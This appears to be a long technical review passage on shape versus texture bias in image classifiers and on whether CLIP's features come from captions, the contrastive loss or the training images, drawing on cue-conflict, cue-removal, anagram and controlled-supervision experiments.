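Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and recorded which of the two people and networks named. Networks also do much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but that may only be because the networks trained on photographs. The team made the cue-conflict images in four steps:

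1. For each of 16 everyday categories, such as cat, bottle and truck, they collected ten pictures of an object on a white background.
2. For each category, they also collected three pictures of its texture. For animals this was usually skin or fur, and for manufactured things it was often many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles.
3. They kept only pictures that AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 all classified correctly, which left 160 objects and 48 textures.
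4. They used style transfer to merge an object picture with a texture picture, and made 80 such images per category.

Style transfer adjusts the pixels of an image until its activations in a trained network meet two targets. Position by position, they should resemble the activations for the object picture, which preserves the layout. The following sums should also resemble those for the texture picture:

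Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p)

Here Fᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. Each sum runs over all positions, so it records which patterns occur together but not where.

Ten people and the four networks then sorted the images into the 16 categories. Shape bias counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested their own copy of VGG-16 on 1,200 cue-conflict images. Its answer matched the shape for 7.6% of the images (about 91) and the texture for 60.1% (about 721). Shape bias excludes the other 388 answers, which matched neither cue, so the network's score was 91 / (91 + 721) = 11.2%.

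In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Hermann and colleagues also tested three of these networks and got lower scores, but the networks ranked in the same order.

### AlexNet and VGG under the same labels

Labels alone can't determine a network's shape bias. AlexNet and VGG-16 learned the same 1,000 classes with the same loss and similar random changes to the images, yet their shape biases differ by 26 percentage points.

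VGG-16 has a low shape bias, but it recognised both shape and texture better than AlexNet when Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the two cues on separate images in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They scored how highly each network ranked the correct class, with 1 as the best score. VGG-16 scored 0.55 for shape and 0.67 for texture, while AlexNet scored 0.36 and 0.56. VGG-16's low shape bias therefore seems to come from a strong response to texture when the two cues conflict. The cue-conflict images may exaggerate this response, because the standard style-transfer method defines texture by the channels of a VGG network.

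Convolutional networks may differ in their shape and texture scores partly because their units take input from areas of different sizes. Kim and colleagues included BagNets, which are modified ResNets whose units take input from patches at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. Their shape scores were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.24, while their texture scores were between 0.72 and 0.80. Across the convolutional networks in the study, those with larger input areas tended to have higher shape scores and lower texture scores. The networks also differ in other ways, so this correlation is only suggestive.

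### Labels, images and cropping

BagNets also show that a network trained on ImageNet's labels can reach most of the usual accuracy by using texture, without ever processing a whole object at once. Geirhos and colleagues report that the 9-pixel version had the correct class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of test images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept its label, so that texture would be useless for predicting the label. On the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, the 9-pixel BagNet reached only 10.0% accuracy, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The labels, loss and architecture were unchanged, so the images must have caused the increase. However, the network's top-choice accuracy on ordinary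 ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training.

Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images like Hermann and Lampinen's, in which small letters form a large one, to name either the large letter (shape) or the small one (texture). Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it with fewer images and less training. These networks can therefore learn shape readily when the labels depend on it.

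Random cropping is one reason why networks trained on ImageNet favour texture over shape. In standard training, a crop can cover as little as 8% of the photograph, which may leave plenty of fur but only part of a dog's outline. When Hermann and colleagues trained on centre crops instead, shape bias rose from 28.2% to 37.5% for AlexNet, from 11.2% to 15.8% for VGG-16 and from 19.5% to 28.4% for ResNet-50.

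Combining other changes to the training images had larger effects. Distorting colours, blurring and adding noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 36.1%. Limiting crops to at least 64% of the photograph then raised it to 48.7%, and stronger distortions with longer training raised it to 62.2%. Over these steps, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

Hermann and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with several objectives. They then froze the convolutional layers and fitted a new classifier for the ImageNet classes. The table shows the results on cue-conflict images in percent.

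| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class labels | 21.9 | 13.5 | 48.2 |
| Exemplar (matching altered copies of a photograph) | 14.4 | 7.5 | 44.7 |
| Predicting how far a photograph was rotated | 32.3 | 14.2 | 29.8 |
| SimCLR | 37.0 | 17.3 | 29.4 |
| Class labels, with SimCLR's changes to the images | 40.4 | 23.1 | 34.0 |

SimCLR's much higher shape bias than standard label training seems to come from the colour distortion and blur in its training rather than its contrastive loss, since label training with the same image changes had an even higher shape bias. The rotation task is better evidence that the objective itself matters. It raised shape bias in both AlexNet, from 29.8% to 47.0%, and ResNet-50, though in ResNet-50 the rise came almost entirely from fewer texture answers.

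Even the texture-biased networks contained plenty of information about shape. Linear probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Shape was harder to decode from the fully connected layers that follow.

### CLIP-type models on the same test

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compared label training with image-text training in two architectures, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt. Shape bias was higher with image-text training, by 7 percentage points for the transformer and 12 points for ConvNeXt. The image-text transformer had the highest shape bias of the four models, at 46.4%, so even the models trained on image-text pairs named the texture more often than the shape.

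The comparison doesn't show that captions caused the gains. The label-trained networks learned from ImageNet-21K and then from the usual 1,000 classes, while the CLIP-type models learned from LAION-400M, a web collection with far more images. Cropping may also have differed. OpenAI's CLIP trained on random square crops of resized images, which usually keep much more of the picture than 8%, and Hermann's results suggest that gentler cropping alone can raise shape bias by several points.

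Vishniakov and colleagues also used ImageNet photographs that annotators had marked for unusual features, such as an object with an atypical texture. For each feature, they divided a model's error rate on the marked photographs by its error rate on all photographs. Unusual texture gave the highest ratio in all four models, but the CLIP-type models had lower ratios than the label-trained ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the CLIP-type models made more errors overall, which lowers the ratio. For example, if both transformers misclassified half of the photographs with unusual textures, the ratio would be 3.4 for the label-trained one, which has an overall error rate of 14.5%, and 1.5 for the CLIP-type one, which has an overall error rate of 33%.

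Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) found in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* that text prompts can also steer the shape bias of models that combine vision and language. In zero-shot classification, "a photo of a cat" and "the outline of a cat" may favour different cues in the same image vector. A shape-bias score for such a model therefore applies to a particular set of prompts.

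### Objections to the cue-conflict test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) mainly argues that cue-conflict images don't test shape against texture fairly. The texture pictures also contain colour and small shapes, such as the dials of many clocks. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, while the shape occupies only part of it. Human participants answered by clicking on icons showing each category's outline, which may have biased them towards shape.

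Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested the complaint about the background by removing the texture from everything outside the object and measuring shape bias again in 86 models. Scores rose substantially across a wide range of models. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as the rise from training on stylised images, even though the networks hadn't changed.

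Kim and colleagues asked people to name both cues in each cue-conflict image. People identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture 42%. The human shape bias of 95.9% may therefore be partly due to people failing to recognise the textures. This makes the contrast between people and networks less clear, though it doesn't explain the networks' preference for texture.

### Removing one cue at a time

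Burgert and colleagues proposed weakening one cue in an ordinary photograph and measuring how much accuracy remains. They used 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- **Global shape:** they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels.
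- **Texture:** they smoothed fine detail with a filter that largely preserves edges.
- **Colour:** they converted the photograph to greyscale.

The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
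| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when images lost their texture, but only 28% when local shape was removed by shuffling pieces of the image. Each piece keeps its texture, so shuffling should have done little harm if the network had classified purely by texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mostly on local shape.

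The result is strong evidence that the network does not use only texture. It is weaker evidence that local shape matters more than texture, because the alterations differ in strength. By the team's measures, a filter of this kind left about 52% of the texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced accuracy more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. When Burgert and colleagues drew the edges from an 8 × 8 shuffle onto unshuffled photographs, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54%, compared with 7% on the shuffled photographs, so the edges alone lowered accuracy considerably.

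The comparison between networks is safer because every network was tested on the same altered photographs. CLIP came closest to people under every alteration except the removal of colour, where EfficientNet, a convolutional network, kept 98.7% of its accuracy, slightly more than CLIP. Burgert and colleagues suggest that matching images with text favours general concepts over low-level visual cues. But when local shape was removed, DeiT, which was trained on ImageNet labels, was less than three points behind CLIP, a difference of about 20 photographs out of 800. Modern training improved ResNet-50 by 34 points with the same class labels. That training was longer and included stronger changes to the images, such as pasting a patch of one photograph into another, which may have prepared the network for shuffled pieces.

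It is also unclear whether the CLIP model learned only from captions. The study's appendix describes it as trained on 400 million image-text pairs and doesn't list it among the models later trained on ImageNet. But the appendix also gives its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet as about 78%, higher than the 76.2% of OpenAI's best and much larger CLIP model. According to the appendix, its training also mixed photographs together, which OpenAI's did not. Such mixing is common when researchers train a model further on ImageNet. The appendix doesn't name the exact version, so some of CLIP's advantage could come from ImageNet labels.

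### Shape and texture scores instead of a ratio

Kim and colleagues object to both the images and the shape-bias formula. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% gets the same score, although it uses both cues far more successfully.

A network can have a higher shape bias without being better at recognising shapes. Kim and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that had undergone strong adversarial training, which uses photographs with small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. Its shape bias on cue-conflict images was 74%, compared with 22% for the ordinarily trained version. On Kim and colleagues' own benchmark, however, its shape score was lower than the ordinary network's (0.43 compared with 0.56), and so was its texture score.

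The benchmark has 6,000 images. Ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, appear as white contours on black, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. For each image, the network ranks the possible classes. The shape and texture scores are each the average of 1/rank for the correct class across the relevant images. If the correct class comes first, second and hundredth for three images, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.50. Shape preference is the shape score divided by the sum of both scores.

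Kim and colleagues fitted linear probes for the ImageNet classes to three OpenCLIP vision transformers. All three had a statistically significant preference for shape, which cue-conflict images had not clearly shown. Three DINOv2 models, trained without captions, also preferred shape, as did a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, which scored 0.72 for shape and 0.64 for texture. A preference for shape on this benchmark therefore doesn't distinguish image-text models from the others.

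The new test has a weakness, since no image puts shape and texture in conflict. It measures how well a network recognises shapes, such as hourglass contours, and textures, such as strawberry patches, and the balance between the two depends on which classes are chosen. Kim and colleagues also judged the benchmark partly by whether it confirmed their expectations, for example that contrastive training should increase shape preference. When they added classes with less distinctive shapes or textures, the expected effects were no longer significant. Separate scores still improve on a single ratio, because a reader can see which score has changed.

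### The same pieces in a different arrangement

Doshi and colleagues devised a test that a model can't pass by relying on texture alone. They used an image generator to make 16 square pieces that show one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and another, such as an elephant, when rearranged. A model scores a point only if it recognises both. The test has 72 pairs of images and nine animals, so random guessing would succeed on about 1% of pairs.

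SigLIP, an image-text model, recognised both animals in 77.8% of pairs. A vision transformer of the same size trained on labels scored 23.6%, although the two models were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 75.0% and 76.4%. This gap is much larger than the one Vishniakov and colleagues found with cue-conflict images. ResNet-50 scored 16.7% and BagNets between 1% and 6%, so clues at the borders between pieces were not enough to recognise both animals.

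Captions again seem unnecessary. A DINOv2 model scored 61.1%, and Doshi and colleagues rank both DINOv2 and the leading image-text models highest. All of these models learned from many more images than ImageNet contains.

The pictures are also painted animals rather than photographs, which could put networks trained on ImageNet at a disadvantage. Requiring correct answers on both pictures in a pair magnifies such a difference. If errors on the two pictures were independent, getting 23.6% of pairs right would correspond to getting 49% of single pictures right, and 77.8% would correspond to 88%.

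A comparison of the models' internal vectors suggests that unfamiliar paintings aren't the whole explanation. In ResNet-50, two pictures made from the same pieces had more similar vectors than two made from different pieces, through the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, another image-text model, this was true in early layers, but by the end the shared pieces made no difference and pictures of the same animal had more similar vectors. Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in DINOv2 so that each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away. In the middle layers, this sharply reduced the score, while blocking only those nearby patches had little effect.

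Stylised training, adversarial training and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer all raised shape bias on cue-conflict images but improved the anagram score little or not at all. A high shape bias can therefore mean that a network has become less sensitive to texture without becoming better at using the arrangement of parts.

### A training schedule modelled on infant vision

Newborns see a blurred, pale world with little contrast. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the development of human eyesight when training image classifiers. They collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and altered the training images to match. Early in training, they blurred the images, removed most of their colour and filtered out spatial frequencies with little contrast. They gradually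 reduced these changes as training went on. They tested the classifiers on normal images.

A ResNet-50 trained normally on ecoset, a set of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, had a shape bias of 34%. The version of the training schedule that most favoured shape gave 90%, close to the human level. A milder version gave 70% and improved accuracy on ecoset from 63.0% to 65.0%. The schedule also worked on ImageNet, in other architectures and with SimCLR's loss, and none of this training used captions.

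Low contrast contributed more to shape bias than blur did. Shape bias was 73% with only the contrast part of the schedule, compared with 41% with only the blur and 44% with blur and faded colour together. The order of the images also contributed. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the stages of development, shape bias was lower.

Doshi's warning applies to these cue-conflict scores, so Lu and colleagues also tested models on scenes whose layout forms a hidden shape. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the strongest schedule identified the shape in 36.2% of images, compared with 8.7% after normal training and 14.3% after training on stylised images. Two versions of CLIP scored 16.7% and 15.5%. Both beat the normally trained classifier, but using the strongest schedule to change how the classifier's training images looked helped much more than switching to a model trained on captions.

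### Colour

Networks can easily learn colour, but ImageNet classifiers don't need it much to recognise everyday objects. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks and people identified objects in greyscale about as well as in colour. In Burgert's test, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 8% of its accuracy without colour.

CLIP's training didn't include the colour shifts that AlexNet and VGG received, which might have made it rely more on colour. Burgert's CLIP model lost less than 2%, which is evidence against this, although some details of its training are uncertain. The sixteen categories, such as dog and truck, are also a poor test of colour because few depend on it.

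The importance of colour varies with the task, even when the architecture stays the same. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, medical images, and aerial and satellite images. Converting the images to greyscale did the most damage in most of the medical datasets, where colour can indicate a disease or a type of cell. Smoothing away texture did the most damage in the aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing have characteristic surface patterns. Colour can also matter for CLIP's features when the classes are fine-grained enough, as with the "blue feathers" feature in Stevens and colleagues' bird classifier.

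## Separating the loss from the data

People often attribute CLIP's distinctive features to language supervision, meaning that it learned from text instead of class labels. As a causal claim, "language supervision produces CLIP's features" has three premises:

1. CLIP-type models have features or abilities that ImageNet classifiers lack.
2. The difference remains when both kinds of network learn from the same images.
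3. The difference depends on the content of the text, and not on something that usually comes with it, such as the contrastive loss.

CLIP's themed units are reasonable evidence for the first premise. Testing the other two requires experiments that keep the training images the same. The stronger claim that these features require language would be false if a network trained on images alone learned them.

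### Labels and captions for the same photographs

Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, where their owners had added titles, descriptions and tags. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) recovered this text for 463,622 of the 1.28 million training images and named the result ImageNet-Captions. One photograph labelled "payphone", for example, is titled "A Phone Call at Night". For 94% of the images, the class name appears somewhere in the text. Because each image has both a label and a caption, the team could train a ResNet-50 classifier on the labels and a CLIP model with the same image encoder on the captions.

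They wanted to know why OpenAI's CLIP is unusually robust, meaning that its accuracy falls less than other networks' when the test images change. Comparing raw accuracies is misleading, because networks that do better on ImageNet usually do better on shifted test images too. Effective robustness corrects for this:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f))

Here β is a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. It gives a network's expected accuracy on the shifted images, based on its ImageNet accuracy. For example, ordinary models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. An ordinary model with 75% on ImageNet should therefore score about 63% on ImageNetV2. OpenAI's CLIP models lose only about 6 points, so a CLIP model with 75% on ImageNet would score about 69%. Its effective robustness would be 69 − 63 =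 6 points.

The network trained on the captions in ImageNet-Captions reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Two classifiers trained with labels on 30% and 40% of the same photographs reached 29.3% and 33.8%. Interpolating between these two classifiers' scores gives the scores expected of a label-trained network that also reaches 31.5% on ImageNet.

| Test images | Expected from labels | Trained on captions | Difference |
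| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | 25.3 | 24.0 | −1.3 |
| Art and other renditions | 11.9 | 10.9 | −1.0 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 4.1 | 2.7 | −1.4 |
| Objects from unusual angles (ObjectNet) | 6.9 | 9.1 | +2.2 |

The captions slightly improved results on ObjectNet and slightly worsened them elsewhere. Fang and colleagues conclude that language supervision alone does not make a network more robust.

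They also tested other possible causes. Using OpenAI's trained text encoder and keeping it fixed raised ImageNet accuracy to 38.3% but added no effective robustness. Changing the wording of the prompts in over a hundred ways didn't add any either, nor did contrastive training on ImageNet photographs without text. Earlier research had shown that training on fewer images from the same source lowers accuracy but not effective robustness.

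The remaining possible explanation for CLIP's robustness was the source of its training images. CLIP-type models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions, have higher effective robustness than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues started with a vision transformer trained on these images with SimCLR's loss and no text. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and trained the network as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the pairs scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust for their accuracy.

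This is strong evidence that the images matter more for robustness than the form of supervision does, but weaker evidence that captions contribute nothing. The ImageNet-Captions networks did poorly on sketches whichever text they learned from, which left little room for a difference to show, and the YFCC classifier still took its labels from captions. Xue and colleagues' theory also predicts a benefit only when there are enough classes and captions describe enough detail, and ImageNet-Captions may have too few classes. Most importantly, these experiments measured accuracy, and two networks can be equally accurate on sketches while using different features.

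Fang and colleagues also trained CLIP with each caption replaced by a sentence made from the label, such as "A photo of a payphone". It scored 50.5% on ImageNet, and the classifier trained on all the labels scored 48.7%, so the contrastive loss was about as good as the classification loss for learning ImageNet's classes. With real captions, CLIP scored 31.5%. The captions' wording and extra content caused the drop, but may also have taught the network things that an ImageNet test doesn't measure.

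### Unbalanced training data

Web collections contain far more pictures of some things than of others. In the labelled part of YFCC, the most common class has 280,351 images and the rarest has one. A classifier trained on such data tends to assign too many images to the common classes, but CLIP-type models are much less prone to this. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of network on the same images to find out why (*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*). They measured bias as the rank correlation between the number of training images in a class and the number of test images the network assigned to it.

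CLIP was less biased than the classifier even when its captions were sentences built from class names, so the content of the text could not fully explain the difference. The captions CLIP chooses from also change with every batch. A batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions contains only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so an image from a rare class is compared with fewer of the common classes.

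To test this, Wen and colleagues trained classifiers that used only some of the classes at each update. Each subset contained the correct classes for the current images plus others drawn at random. This brought the bias down to about the level of CLIP trained on class names, so an ordinary classifier can reach this level without captions. Subsets of around 100 classes worked best. Wen and colleagues suggest that leaving out most of the common classes lets training focus on recognising the rare ones.

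Captions still help. CLIP became both less biased and more accurate as the text became more descriptive, going from titles alone to titles, descriptions and tags. A good text encoder also lets an image encoder recognise classes it has no training images for. In one test, the researchers removed all images of some classes and trained a new image encoder with OpenAI's text encoder, which they kept fixed. The new image encoder could still recognise many of the missing classes. Using the text encoder's vectors as fixed weights in a classifier had little effect until the researchers also restricted each update to a random subset of classes.

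A similar effect appeared in DINO, which trains without labels or text by comparing images with a large set of learned categories called prototypes. DINO did worse on 11 of 12 other datasets when trained on an unbalanced web collection instead of ImageNet. Using a random 16,384 of its 65,536 prototypes at each update closed most of the gap.

Unlike Fang and colleagues, Wen and colleagues also measured the image vectors. With a fixed, pretrained text encoder, CLIP preserved more of the differences between images of the same class than a classifier did, even when the classifier used the same text vectors as its weights. Both used the same images and text vectors, which suggests that the training task caused the difference. The result also fits Kornblith's finding that losses can differ greatly in how much they reduce the differences within each class.

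CLIP tolerates unbalanced data only to a degree. It is still less accurate on rare classes on average, though its accuracy varies widely among them. By one count, the names of 29 ImageNet classes each appear fewer than ten times in YFCC-15M, and a CLIP model trained on that dataset reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of those classes.

### Bird species and descriptions of birds

In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) tested which parts of an image networks rely on after learning from labels or captions. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, in which annotators had outlined the bird and marked 15 parts, such as the beak, throat and left wing. Each photograph also has ten captions that describe the bird's appearance without mentioning its species or the background.

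The experiment had two stages, with three runs for each kind of training:

1. Two copies of an ImageNet-trained vision transformer learned from the same bird photographs. One learned to name the species. The other passed its output to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the training rewarded correct captions. Most of GPT-2's weights stayed fixed, so training changed mainly the image encoder and its connection to GPT-2.
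2. Both encoders then learned to name the species for five passes through the training photographs, with the same settings.

Accuracy was almost the same at the end, 85.7% for the network that started with labels and 84.7% for the one that started with captions. To compare the evidence behind these answers, the researchers computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each patch of an image contributes. Attention rollout does this by combining the attention patterns A of all L layers:

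R = Norm(A₁ + I) × … × Norm(A_L + I)

The identity matrix I stands for the part of each patch's vector that passes through a layer unchanged, and Norm makes each row add up to one. The summary token's row in R gives each patch's share. The gradient-weighted version also weights each attention head by its effect on the predicted class.

Kibria and Lafond scored the maps in five ways. They covered patches in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and each time averaged the network's remaining confidence in the correct species. They measured the share of the saliency that fell on the background, and divided the average saliency near the marked parts by the average on the rest of the bird. They also computed how far the saliency would have to move to match a map of the parts.

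| Measure | Better if | Gradient-weighted: labels | Gradient-weighted: captions | Rollout: labels | Rollout: captions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence, most important patches covered first | lower | 0.176 | 0.133 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| Confidence, least important patches covered first | higher | 0.772 | 0.705 | 0.782 | 0.714 |
| Share on background | lower | 0.685 | 0.614 | 0.612 | 0.564 |
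| Parts compared with rest of bird | higher | 1.134 | 1.225 | 1.102 | 1.113 |
| Distance from parts | lower | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.133 |

The clearest difference is in the background. The effect size there, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences between paired images, was 0.74 with gradient weighting and 1.77 with rollout. The effect on the ratio for bird parts was only about 0.22. The covering tests are ambiguous because the caption network lost confidence faster whichever patches were covered first. Its lower score in the first row may partly reflect greater sensitivity to any covering.

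The team repeated the experiment with 37 breeds of cats and dogs, using machine-written captions that described both the animal and its surroundings. The background's share again fell with captions, from 0.53 to 0.48 in one kind of map and from 0.42 to 0.38 in the other. This suggests that the earlier drop did not occur only because the original captions never mention the background. With a larger vision transformer trained on the birds, all five measures moved in the same direction as before, though the background share under rollout fell only from 0.687 to 0.680.

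The main weakness is that one network trained on species labels in both stages, and the other only in the second. If species labels lead a network to use habitat as a clue, less training on them could reduce the background's share even if the captions had no effect. A third network that skipped the first stage would have tested this. The reported p-values are also too small, because the 8,646 comparisons per measure come from 2,882 test photographs and only three training runs of each kind.

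This is nevertheless one of the few controlled experiments that measures more than accuracy. It shows that the first stage of training still had an effect after both networks had learned the same task. It is less clear whether CLIP's training would have the same lasting effect, because the captions were used to train a network to write text, not to match text with images, and both encoders had already learned ImageNet's labels.

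### Captions compared with images alone

SimCLR, which learns from images alone, and CLIP can use almost the same contrastive loss. Santurkar and colleagues trained both on the roughly 120,000 photographs in COCO, with the same ResNet-50 encoder and the same random changes to the images. Each photograph has five captions by crowd workers, who were told to describe the important parts of the scene. The table gives the average accuracy of linear probes on 12 other datasets.

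| Training on COCO photographs | Average probe accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Classification with object labels | 47.2% |
| SimCLR, without text | 56.0% |
| CLIP, one caption per photograph | 57.5% |
| CLIP, one generated list of the labelled objects | 59.2% |
| CLIP, a caption chosen from five at each step | 61.3% |

Using a single human caption per image added only 1.5 points over image-only training, and varying the caption added another 3.8. SimCLR gets this kind of variety by randomly altering each photograph, while standard CLIP training always uses the same caption for an image.

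The list of objects contains roughly the same information as the labels in the first row, yet training on it with CLIP's loss produced features that scored 12 points higher on other datasets. Richer language can't explain that gap, so the more likely cause is the loss or other settings that changed with it. Human language did help when the network had several texts for each photograph. Five human captions gave 61.3%, compared with 59.3% for five generated lists.

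These results depend heavily on the random changes to the images. CLIP's average fell by about 10% when it used its usual cropping without SimCLR's colour changes and blurring. Comparing CLIP and SimCLR with their standard settings would therefore have mixed the effects of captions and image processing.

Training with captions also gave worse features than SimCLR when the collection was small, with fewer than about 50,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, 200,000 from Conceptual Captions (a filtered web collection) or 500,000 from YFCC. Above those sizes CLIP did better, and giving SimCLR more images did not close the gap.

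The different thresholds reflect how well the captions describe the images. Flickr users often write something that adds to a photograph, because viewers can already see what it shows. Santurkar and colleagues estimated how descriptive captions were from BLIP's image-text matching score. COCO's captions were the most descriptive by this measure, and YFCC's were the least. As training data, one COCO pair was worth about two pairs from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC.

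They then changed the text and kept the images. With the original text for 100,000 YFCC images, CLIP's probe accuracy was 34.7%. Replacing that text with one BLIP caption per image raised accuracy to 54.8%, and using five captions raised it to 58.8%. SimCLR scored 55.5%. On Conceptual Captions, where the original text was already more descriptive, a single BLIP caption made almost no difference (53.1% and 53.7%). The loss and the images were the same in each comparison of captions, so this is good evidence that the content of the text shapes the representation. Some of the gain may come from knowledge that BLIP acquired from its own training pairs and passed on in its captions.

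### Car models and printed words

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with 10 million web images, a much larger dataset than COCO. They trained the same vision transformer for 20 passes over the data, either with CLIP's loss and captions or with DINO's loss and no text. Linear probes gave nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO) and on ImageNetV2 (53.0% and 53.5%). The ImageNetV2 result is consistent with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that captions don't explain robustness.

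Finer categories gave different results. CLIP scored higher than DINO on car models (74.7% to 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% to 43.0%), but slightly lower on flowers (78.7% to 80.7%), so captions don't help with every fine distinction. Perhaps people often name the model when they post a picture of a car but may not name the species when they post a flower, though the team didn't count such names in the captions.

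Liu and colleagues tested the encoders on questions about images by putting each into the language model LLaVA. CLIP scored 47.5% on questions that require reading words in the image, and DINO scored 40.0%. The gap narrowed from 7.5 points to 3.8 with a different language model, Qwen2, so part of the gap depends on how the language model uses the image vectors. The encoders were almost equal on questions about charts and documents. They also replaced CLIP's loss with SigLIP's, which scores each image-caption pair separately, and tried a large pretrained language model as the text encoder. Both changes slightly lowered LLaVA's average score, so CLIP's advantage doesn't seem to depend on the exact form of caption matching.

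They also compared the vectors directly. For pictures of different letters and numbers, the average cosine similarity was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO. CLIP therefore spread the characters further apart, and the difference is large enough to suggest that characters are more salient in CLIP. For grids, dots and other patterns, the averages were 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO. This difference is too small to support the team's further claim that DINO is more sensitive to visual patterns, particularly as raw similarities can differ between networks for other reasons.

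The images and architecture were the same, but DINO's loss also needs altered copies of each image. Some of the difference may come from what those alterations teach a network to ignore. In this experiment, training with captions gave better features for car models and printed words than DINO's training did, but image-only training may still be able to learn such features.

### Image-only training on two billion images

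In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers with 1 to 7 billion weights on 2 billion web images. They trained some with DINOv2's method, which uses only the images, and others with CLIP's, which also uses their captions. They then connected each frozen encoder to the same language model, Llama 3, and tested the combined system on 16 sets of questions about images.

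CLIP's scores largely stopped improving at 3 billion weights, while those of DINOv2, which trains on images alone, continued to rise. With 5 billion or more weights, DINOv2 could exceed CLIP's average. The 7-billion-weight DINOv2 also caught up with CLIP on questions about text and charts after processing 8 billion images, counting repeats. Networks trained on unlabeled ImageNet photographs did not improve with size, so larger networks also needed more varied images to improve.

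Fan and colleagues suspected that the image-only networks were learning to read from text in the pictures. They used another model to select images that contain text, and then a smaller group of images showing charts, tables or documents. The table gives scores for encoders with 2 billion weights, each trained on 2 billion images, counting repeats.

| Training | Share of images used | All questions | Text and charts | Charts only | OCRBench |
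| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 100% | 53.0 | 36.1 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| DINOv2's method | 100% | 50.8 | 26.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| DINOv2's method, images with text | 50.3% | 53.4 | 33.2 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| DINOv2's method, charts and documents | 1.3% | 53.7 | 40.4 | 47.5 | 29.4 |

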